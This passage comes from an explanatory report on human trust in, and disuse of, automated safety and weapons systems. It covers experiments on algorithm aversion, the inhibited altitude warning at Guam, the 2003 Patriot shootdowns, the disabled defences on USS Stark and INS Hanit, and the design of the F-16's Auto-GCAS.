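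The effort of changing modes can keep people in whichever mode they started with. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days and could control each of three subsystems manually or automatically. One subsystem failed from time to time. Participants differed widely in how much automation they used, but they rarely switched modes during a session, even after a failure.

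This seems to contradict the forecasting studies, where seeing errors turned people against the model. The difference may lie in the decision participants faced. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose a method for future forecasts, while Lee and Moray's participants had to interrupt a running process to change anything. Errors may therefore matter most when people first decide whether to adopt a system, or when something else forces them to reconsider. Habit may also keep a system off once operators have switched it off.

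### Blame

Operators may also avoid a system because they expect to be blamed for what it does. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor or technician who expects this reaction could have a good personal reason not to use a helpful system.

The evidence on penalties is weaker. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that when failure carries severe penalties, operators will work harder at doing the task themselves, so disuse may be a bigger problem than misuse in combat. They cite interviews in which some soldiers from the 1991 Gulf War said they had turned their automated systems off. But they also predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse among students, and none of the experiments varied either. Fear of blame could also lead operators to follow a warning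 they privately doubt, because if they ignore it and it turns out to be right, there will be evidence against them.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In contrast to research on aversion, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, though it describes the earlier evidence as mixed. In earlier studies, people relied on friends more than on recommendation software in matters of taste, such as books, films and jokes. People who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. But with logic problems, people agreed more with an argument when they believed a computer had produced it.

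These findings are compatible with the experiments on aversion if people start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it after seeing mistakes. The control groups in the forecasting studies had more confidence in the model than in the human. Students in one soldier-detection experiment expected a computer aid to make about 14 errors in 200 photographs and a human partner to make about 46. So rejection is most likely when people have seen the system fail, feel capable of doing the task themselves, or regard the task as a matter of personal judgement. Operators meet the first two conditions more often than most laboratory participants because they work with the same system for months and usually know the job.

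### The altitude warning at Guam

Early on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 from Seoul crashed into high ground about three miles from the airport on the Pacific island of Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000). The controllers' radar software included a function meant to alert them when an aircraft flew too low. It produced no alert for flight 801 because staff had deliberately switched it off across almost all of the island's airspace.

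They had done so to get rid of nuisance alarms, which are warnings that may be technically correct but come too early or are too trivial to be useful. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a document from the investigation, describes how it happened. In March 1993, staff prepared new settings that confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. People at the Guam facility, the regional office and a technical centre had reportedly agreed to this until someone found a better solution, but no record of the agreement exists. The settings took effect in February 1995. Evaluators noted that July that the warning was inhibited, but a new version of the software in April 1996 kept the same settings.

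The accident report gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach adequately, and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor him. The board names the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing to those failures. It also finds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control, contributed to the accident by inhibiting the warning and failing to manage the system properly. The FAA's own account of the crash, *Boeing 747-300*, gives "reliability concerns" as the reason for the inhibition.

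The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, controllers would have received roughly 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash. If the warning would certainly have saved the 228 people who died, inhibiting it was worthwhile only if 70 nuisance alarms did as much harm as one death. If it had only a one in ten chance of saving them, the number of alarms equal to one death rises to 700.

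The sum makes the decision look worse than it did at the time, because it covers a period that ended in a crash. Most airports could go for decades without an accident that such a warning would prevent. The sum also holds only if people would have acted on the alert. According to the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), which reproduces the board's findings, the tower controller had to pass the alert to the crew, and the crew had to respond. Controllers who had seen thousands of nuisance alarms might have been as slow to act as the students in the gauge experiment.

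But instead of inhibiting the warning almost everywhere, staff could have adjusted it to give fewer nuisance alarms. The FAA did so less than three weeks after the crash, when the temporary measure had been in force for two and a half years. Pilots may not have been told about the measure, because investigators could not find the notice to them that the 1995 evaluation mentioned. The FAA then tested the warning from the air at 23 other sites and found another inhibited area that nobody had known about, at Florence, South Carolina.

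## What went wrong when air defences fired by mistake, and when they were left off?

The altitude warning at Guam could annoy controllers, but an air defence system can bring down an aircraft. If its rules are wrong, it may destroy a friendly aircraft within minutes of detecting it, and if its crew have left it inactive, a missile may arrive before anyone turns the system on. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark in 1987 and the Israeli corvette INS Hanit in 2006 while automatic defences that might have stopped them were inactive.

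### The Tornado that gave no reply

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, explains why the Patriot's crew fired. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards them. They queried it with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

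Patriot's criteria for recognising hostile missiles were too broad. The computer used flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. Like a low alarm threshold, such broad criteria made false alarms more likely, and most of the objects descending towards a coalition air base were presumably friendly.

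The criteria also treated failure to answer an IFF query as a sign of hostility, so an aircraft with a broken IFF could be mistaken for a missile, which cannot answer. One encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the misclassification, but the board concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had found the IFF working before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.

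The board named seven other contributory factors.

| Contributory factor | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a misclassified friendly aircraft. |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. |
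| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. |
| The battery's IFF | It had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. |
| Airspace planning | The procedures for returning aircraft did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely paths of their missiles. |
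| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without a working IFF. |

The computer's bad logic was therefore one of several faults that had to occur together. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. With better communications, they would have been more likely to recognise it as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Mode 1 codes are less certain to have helped, because a power failure might have disabled that mode too. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, so punishing them would not have made the next battery less likely to fire.

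### How Patriot's automatic mode came into use

Patriot can operate in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each engagement, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the US Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's study of the 2003 shootdowns.

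The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's operators gave it permission to start, and the computer largely took over. That was reasonable in a nuclear war, when the tolerance for risk would be very high. But Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode also gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

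When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to direct each step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and Hawley writes that the Army came home complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and unsuccessfully urged caution about the automatic mode. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

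Hawley attributes both shootdowns in 2003 to this reliance on automatic mode, whereas the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. The difference is not very important, because the crew had a minute to decide and little information beyond the computer's classification, whether they had to press a button or just let an automatic launch go ahead.

### How the F/A-18 was lost under a rule meant to restore control

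After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted each target checked again before anything fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, so their behaviour now depended on both settings.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | Nothing fires. | A launcher fires if an operator authorises it. |
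| **Automatic mode** | Nothing fires. | A launcher fires unless an operator stops it. |

Then radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted them to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile neared where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched to its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter instead, and destroyed it.

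Under the new rule, a person controlled the launchers' status but not the decision to attack a particular track. In semi-automatic mode, the director's order would have had the effect he intended. But the Army could not simply have used that mode, because it gives too little automated help against ballistic missiles. Patriot had no setting in which the computer would work out the interception and then wait for permission, so the Army used standby as a makeshift substitute.

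An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns did what they had been trained to do.

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, went further and forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask first, so the order in effect took Patriot out of action. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

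Whether the restriction was sensible depends on how much harm it might have caused. Hawley counts 11 engagements in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft, which gives Patriot a precision of about 82 percent. If Patriot stopped all nine other targets, and nobody else could have, leaving it free to fire was worthwhile as long as the benefit of stopping a missile was more than about two-ninths of the harm of losing a friendly aircraft. The benefit of stopping a ballistic missile aimed at a crowded camp could easily be that large. However, 11 engagements are too few to establish an error rate. The true share of false engagements could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The Air Force also had to act after two losses in a short war, before anyone had finished investigating.

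The Army made slower changes of its own. It accepted that Patriot is not always right, added oversight to decisions to fire, and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Trainees now learn how to query the system to check its classifications. But the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and it still reassigned operators before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

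Hawley doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a system that rarely needs them. The general who asked for the study of the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the term, and in practice it may mean little more than having someone in the operator's seat.

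### Did the Patriot crews trust the system too much?

One objection to dividing the problem into harmful errors and disuse is that it leaves out a third risk, operators who trust a system too much. Hawley's account supports this objection, because he names such misuse as a major contributor to both shootdowns. The British finding that crews learned to trust Patriot supports his account.

The objection is right about causes. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado, but they would not have prevented the false ballistic missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18. If engineers treat each shootdown only as a fault in the system's logic, they will correct one rule at a time and crews will remain ready to act on the next error, so overtrust needs a separate remedy.

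But overtrust could hurt people only when Patriot was wrong, and the harm was then the same as that caused by bad logic. It therefore makes more sense to treat overtrust as one reason operators fail to catch a system's errors than as a third kind of loss.

The evidence of overtrust is also clearer in the Army's doctrine than in the crews' thinking. The battery that shot down the Tornado did try to identify it. With a minute to decide and poor communications, a more sceptical crew could have done little except wait. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it might have killed the battery's crew if the target had been a missile. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case was not ready to let Patriot fire, but he misjudged what his order would do. Hawley had also been warning against automatic mode for more than a decade, so he had reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right.

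He wants crews to learn from experience when they can rely on Patriot and when they need to check it more closely, which Lee and See call specificity. He does not conclude that they should simply trust it less, because operators who supervise the system too closely may be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

### USS Stark and a gun on standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles at a range of about a mile, but the gun did not fire. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with the opinions blacked out, found that the gun was in "stand-by" throughout the attack, but the released findings do not give a reason.

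The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, published days after the attack, quotes the reason Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, gave for normally keeping the gun in manual mode: in automatic mode, it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly under the rules then in force.

Parts of Brindel's account were wrong. He said the crew were switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, but according to the U.S. Navy, nobody had taken it out of stand-by. He also said he was in the command centre during the attack, but he was in his cabin. His description of his usual policy may still be accurate. Unnamed industry sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* questioned the reasoning behind that policy, saying operators could program a Phalanx to look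 only for objects moving as fast as a rocket. If so, Brindel gave up more protection than he needed to, though people in the industry had an interest in defending the gun.

His worry was realistic. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx gun on another American frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at decoys and hit a friendly battleship, USS Missouri. Less than four years earlier, a gun of the same type had not fired at two incoming missiles.

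Brindel's stated reason was a narrow distrust of the automatic mode, which he doubted could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones in a crowded area. He did not claim that the gun was unreliable against missiles, although he had some grounds for concern. It had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, and he had accepted an assurance that it would still work in a backup setting.

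Whether the gun was in standby or automatic mode also mattered less than whether anyone was ready to change it. The officers on watch assumed that the Iraqi aircraft would fly past, and an analysis of the attack published by the U.S. Naval Institute explains why that seemed likely. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. They had made 330 attack flights in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. Given that record, leaving the gun in manual mode was defensible if someone could switch it over in time.

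According to the U.S. Navy, the operator of Stark's gun left for the toilet at about 8.50 pm without telling the officer in charge of the watch, and he had not returned when the missiles hit at about 9.09. The aircraft turned towards Stark at 9.05, but nobody noticed for two minutes, and by then it was firing its first missile. The ensign who was to take over the weapons console had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair.

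Stark's crew had safer options than automatic mode. Three days earlier, an Iraqi fighter had approached the destroyer USS Coontz in a similar way. According to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis, Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that her weapons could aim at the fighter, loaded a missile onto its launcher and armed her decoys. They did not fire, and the fighter never turned towards them. Stark's crew could have made the same preparations without risking a friendly aircraft.

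It is uncertain whether the gun would have saved the ship. Sharp's report said the combat system had the "inherent capability" to defend the ship if properly employed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel later disagreed in a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. He admitted deficiencies in the watch but mainly blamed the ship's radars and electronics. The missiles may also have approached along the edge of the gun's blind zone, in which case the crew would have had to turn the ship as well as switch the gun to automatic.

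In a clearer case of disuse on Stark, the sailor at the main console for detecting enemy radar signals had switched off the sound that warned of an incoming missile. He said it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. Frequent alarms led to the same response at Guam. Switching off the sound on Stark may have made no difference, because neither operator saw a missile warning on the screen, and the software may have been unable to recognise the Exocets properly.

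### INS Hanit and a threat that nobody expected

On 14 July 2006, during the war in Lebanon, Hezbollah fired a radar-guided C-802 missile from the shore and hit the Israeli ship INS Hanit, killing four sailors. The ship carried Barak missiles, which could shoot down such a weapon. According to the Jerusalem Post, an Israeli naval inquiry found that an officer had switched off the Barak system an hour earlier without telling the captain.

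Early accounts differ on why the interception system was off. Yedioth Internet reported from a first inquiry that it was off because Israeli aircraft were operating nearby. Norman Polmar, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), gave a similar explanation but added that the captain had apparently turned off some of the systems himself. According to Globes (2006), the navy's investigation found that the ships' systems were on standby because nobody had identified a threat from anti-ship missiles. The later inquiry showed that Polmar was wrong about who had switched the system off. The head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, attributed the officers' actions to the belief that there was no missile threat.

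Both reasons may have played a part. If there are no missiles to stop, it makes sense to switch off a system that might shoot at friendly aircraft overhead. None of these accounts suggests that the officer distrusted Barak's ability to stop a missile. The effect was the same as disuse, since the ship lost a defence it needed, but the mistake was about the enemy's weapons.

Operators who believe there is no threat will see even the smallest risk to a friendly aircraft as reason enough to switch a system off, however accurate it is. Better intelligence might have changed the officer's mind where a better detector would not. Military Intelligence said it had told the navy about the missiles in 2003. On the morning of the attack, one naval official raised the possibility that Hezbollah had Iranian missiles, but senior officers on the ship called the threat "imaginary and groundless".

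A standing rule to keep the defence systems on could have protected the ship even without that warning. In Ynet's *IDF source*, an official argues that they should have been on regardless of what the navy knew. This makes sense if intelligence is often incomplete, but it would also have exposed returning Israeli aircraft to any mistakes the system made. The inquiry's finding about the captain suggests a more modest rule that nobody may switch off a ship's main missile defence without the captain's knowledge.

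Ben Bashat argued that the strike could not have been prevented even with all of Hanit's systems working. Instruments on two other Israeli ships had detected the missile, but their crews mistook it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. This is a good reason to doubt that Hanit's crew would have recognised it in time, particularly as they had only about 20 seconds, according to Globes. It is a weaker reason to doubt that automatic interception would have worked, since the system would not have had to wait for the crew to recognise the missile. But an automatic system could also mistake a returning jet for a missile and shoot it down.

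## How did the US Air Force build a collision avoidance system that pilots leave on?

Designers can sometimes remove operators' reasons for switching a system off, and the US Air Force did so with a safety system for its F-16 fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) notes that pilots can turn Auto-GCAS off, so it protects only those who leave it on.

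### Six warning systems and an unchanged crash rate

Auto-GCAS addresses controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation or loss of consciousness. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16 to prevent these crashes, but Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came so early that they annoyed pilots, who ignored them or switched them off.

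Disuse was only part of the problem. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, credit terrain warnings with significantly reducing crashes into the ground across aviation as a whole. But fighter pilots routinely dive at the ground, so a warning that suits an airliner can sound during a normal attack run. They also turn hard enough to faint, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to any warning. We cannot tell from the unchanged accident rate how many pilots died because they had silenced a warning and how many died because no warning could have helped them.

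The automatic alternative took 30 years to reach ordinary squadrons. Work began in 1984 on an experimental F-16, which used a radar altimeter to measure its distance to the ground. A digital terrain map replaced the altimeter in the early 1990s. By 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for the project, and the team turned to Sweden for help. In 2003, the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents, and Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the case for the system. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that Mapes found the earlier analysis had left out flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident rates. With the hours included, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from neither combat nor mechanical failure.

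Attitudes also slowed the project. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that test pilots said combat systems often had a higher funding priority than safety systems, and that some decision makers still believed good pilots do not crash. Supporters therefore promoted Auto-GCAS as a way to improve combat as well as safety. In 2001, Major Aaron George, a pilot in the squadron that tested the system, flew into the ground in an aircraft without it. He and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died. A later commander of the squadron told Air Force Reserve Command that Auto-GCAS could have saved them.

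### How the system recovers an aircraft

The system works in five steps:

1. The navigation equipment fixes the aircraft's position over a digital terrain map, which the pilot loads before takeoff.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's path over the map, including the path it would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It draws a profile of the highest ground ahead.
4. It compares the recovery path with the profile. As long as the path clears the ground, the computer does nothing.
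5. If the path is about to touch the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, which makes the pilot feel five times heavier than normal. It returns control once the aircraft is safe.

The computer acts only when waiting any longer would make a safe recovery impossible or too uncertain. A pilot can dive steeply at a target and pull up late without interference, as long as enough room remains to recover.

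Shapiro describes a training flight in which a student fainted during a turn of more than 8g. The aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. The student's instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, radioed him to recover. The warning was correct and timely, but the student could not respond. Less than four seconds before impact, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed by itself. O'Sullivan did not know whether the student had woken up or the collision avoidance system had acted until they watched the recording after the flight.

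A conscious pilot can add to the recovery. In the first rescue the Air Force credits to the system, the pilot also pulled back on the stick himself and reached 7g, according to Air Force Magazine. He levelled out roughly 1,300 feet higher than he would have with the computer alone.

### Why avoiding a collision comes last

The designers ranked three requirements:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
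2. **Do not impede.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, fights other aircraft or flies in close formation.
3. **Avoid collisions.** It must automatically steer the aircraft away from the ground.

Preventing crashes, the system's purpose, ranks last because an aircraft without Auto-GCAS already does no harm of the first two kinds. If the system caused either, pilots would have a good reason to turn it off. Engineers must also follow the ranking when the requirements conflict. If an earlier recovery would prevent a few more crashes but also interrupt ordinary low flying, they must choose the later one and accept the extra crashes.

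They gave up little by doing so. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. A more cautious version that prevented all of these deaths when switched on would still save fewer people than the existing system if annoyed pilots had turned it off in more than 2 percent of the flights that would otherwise end in such a crash. Pilots' response to the earlier warnings made this a realistic concern.

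### The nuisance budget

To avoid unwanted recoveries, the Auto-GCAS designers had to know when pilots would consider a recovery premature. They measured time, counting back from the last moment at which a hard recovery would just clear the ground. Earlier efforts had looked for a minimum height, but an aircraft at a given height may have plenty of time in a shallow descent and none in a steep dive.

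In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, so the team could identify runs on which they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The team found that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was "aggressive" and "timely". An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A gentle one would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still be attacking a target. A recovery is timely if it starts no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment.

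Those 1.5 seconds are the "nuisance budget". The engineers had to allow for every uncertainty within that time, including errors in the map, in the aircraft's measured position and in the computer's prediction of the recovery. The greater the uncertainty, the earlier the recovery has to begin. A more accurate map therefore reduces the conflict between safety and nuisance, because the computer can start the recovery later without increasing the risk of hitting the ground.

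The budget also rules out solving the problem with a better warning. According to Niedober and colleagues, earlier research showed that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A warning would have to come at least that long before the last safe moment, which is half a second earlier than the pilot will accept. The designers therefore had to take the pilot's reaction time out of the sequence.

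The safety margin shrinks as the computer waits. If a hypothetical aircraft is losing 150 metres of height per second over flat ground, each second of waiting uses up 150 metres of spare height.

| Time left when the recovery starts | Height to spare at the lowest point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 300 m | Pilots consider it too early. A warning needs at least this long. |
| 1.5 seconds | 225 m | This is the earliest start that pilots accept. |
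| 0.8 seconds | 120 m | Pilots accept it, and a 50-metre error in the map leaves 70 m. |
| 0.25 seconds | 38 m | Pilots accept it, but a 50-metre error in the map causes a crash. |

Published accounts differ on when in this range the system acts. Koltai and colleagues put the recovery at 1.5 seconds, while Burns told Air Force Magazine that the designers chose between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds. Both accounts could be right if 1.5 seconds is the earliest the system acts and it usually acts later, but the later times leave much less room for error.

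The F-22 fighter has a simpler system that uses the same recovery manoeuvres but starts them at a preset altitude. It needs no terrain map, but if engineers set the altitude high enough for a steep, fast dive, the system will also interrupt shallow dives that are still safe.

The test programme that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, and Shapiro reports that none of the recoveries failed. The true failure rate in similar conditions was therefore probably below about 0.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This figure does not cover conditions that the testers never tried. It also does not show how often the system would interrupt ordinary squadron flying, because the testers deliberately provoked the recoveries.

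### What test pilots and engineers thought of it

Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS and had a median of two and a half years' experience with it. Lyons and colleagues did their own analysis of the answers and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and its familiar manoeuvre, which resembles what they train to do themselves.

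Eleven of the pilots marked on Lee and See's diagram how much they had trusted the system when they first encountered it and how much they trusted it after flying with it. Most began in the area of distrust and ended slightly below the diagonal line. Fifteen engineers surveyed by Niedober and colleagues gave similar answers. Both groups called their remaining doubt "healthy skepticism" and considered it part of their job. The marks do not prove that trust was calibrated, because the participants estimated both their own trust and the system's capability, and had to recall their earlier views.

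The researchers also asked how much automation each group would accept, on a scale from 1 to 10. Eighty percent of the engineers and 65 percent of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. The pilots' answer is surprising because fighter pilots value control of their aircraft, but these pilots had repeatedly seen the system take control only when they would have wanted to pull up themselves.

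Some interviews suggested that pilots might not use Auto-GCAS in future. Several pilots thought it would help their colleagues but didn't think they needed it themselves. The researchers also heard a rumour that the system did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it. A false rumour like this can lower trust even when the system has made no error, and better engineering will not correct it.

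Other comments suggested misuse. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it. If many pilots did the same, the added risk would offset part of the system's protection. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

This worry led to a dispute over the display. Two arrowheads, or chevrons, move towards each other across the pilot's view and meet when the recovery begins. Supporters argued that the chevrons prepare pilots for the manoeuvre and let them pull up before the system does. Critics feared that pilots would use the chevrons as a gauge to fly closer to the ground. Pilots who test systems under development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test them for operational use wanted them on. The recovery still happens if a pilot ignores the chevrons,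 whereas the old warnings worked only if the pilot responded.

The interviews are good evidence of what can make pilots trust or doubt such a system, but not of how common each attitude is. The 15 pilots were not a random sample, and even if they had been, three out of 15 would be compatible with a true share of about 4 to 48 percent. They had also helped to develop the system, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have made their answers too positive. One of the researchers, NASA's Mark Skoog, had himself published work on the system's terrain data. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show which design choice caused the trust.

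### What operational pilots thought of it

Ordinary squadron pilots are a harder test because they did not choose the system or help build it. A four-year field study set out to track how their trust changed as they gained experience. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the researchers planned to record the pilots' concerns as well as the benefits they saw. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report on interviews from the first year in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They found that some influences raised trust and others lowered it, but concluded that F-16 pilots generally received the system well.

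In a separate study of what makes pilots trust the system, 142 operational pilots answered an online survey. Only about 12 percent reported experiencing an automatic recovery. The rest had to form their opinion from training, other pilots' stories and flights on which the system did nothing. For them, a low rate of unwanted recoveries would have been the only part of its performance they could observe directly.

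These results agree with the test pilots' view, but they come from questions about trust rather than records of use. Data on how many hours pilots fly with the system on and off, and why they switch it off, would show how far the Air Force has solved the problem of disuse.

### The pilots it has saved

The system entered service in September 2014 and made its first rescue that November. The highest Air Force count, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, comes from an undated AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The page must be later than another AFRL count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, in which the most recent rescue was in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In 2016, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16. It has already saved more pilots than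 expected, but not yet as many aircraft.

Each rescue shows that the system was on when a pilot needed it. It is sometimes a matter of judgement whether the pilot would otherwise have died. The unconscious student almost certainly would have, but a pilot who was already pulling back on the stick might have escaped without help. The totals also leave out less favourable events, such as unwanted recoveries and crashes that happened while the system was off.

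The Air Force extended Auto-GCAS to the F-35 in 2019. Aircraft at two bases began using it seven years early, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Air Force F-35s Are Getting Ground Collision Avoidance Tech 7 Years Early*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the F-35A would get it first, followed by the B and C versions, and that the system would probably prevent about 26 crashes over the life of the fleet.

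Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes an effort to expand and upgrade the F-16 version. Taiwan's military asked the US Air Force to speed up installation after one of its F-16V fighters crashed into the sea in January 2026. The United States released new flight control software in July for the two sides to test, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

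### A helicopter crew who had to engage the automation

The UH-60M Black Hawk that crashed in the Gulf of Mexico in 2015 also had automation that might have helped its crew, but they had to engage its automatic hover themselves. Brill and colleagues report that the cloud was lower and the visibility worse than the briefing had indicated, and that the crew never gained an accurate picture of their situation. Brill and colleagues blame distrust for the crew's delay in engaging the hover, but cite no finding by the accident investigators to support this.

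The hover had the same weakness as the F-16's old warnings, because it depended on a disoriented crew to recognise the danger and respond. Auto-GCAS doesn't depend on the pilot in this way, but its designers could define a last safe moment, after which almost no pilot would object to a recovery. That moment is harder to define for a helicopter, because helicopter pilots often fly slowly and close to the ground on purpose. A hover that engaged itself at the wrong time could interrupt a landing, which would give crews a reason to turn it off.

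## Why do security teams switch off automatic blocking?

The engineers of the F-16's collision avoidance system could calculate the last moment at which a recovery would still work, so they designed it to leave the pilot in control until then. Security teams can't calculate an equivalent moment for stopping an intruder, who may steal data within minutes of breaking in or stay for months without touching anything. They therefore have to decide in advance which actions the software may take by itself, and some don't allow any.

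### Reporting an attack or acting on it

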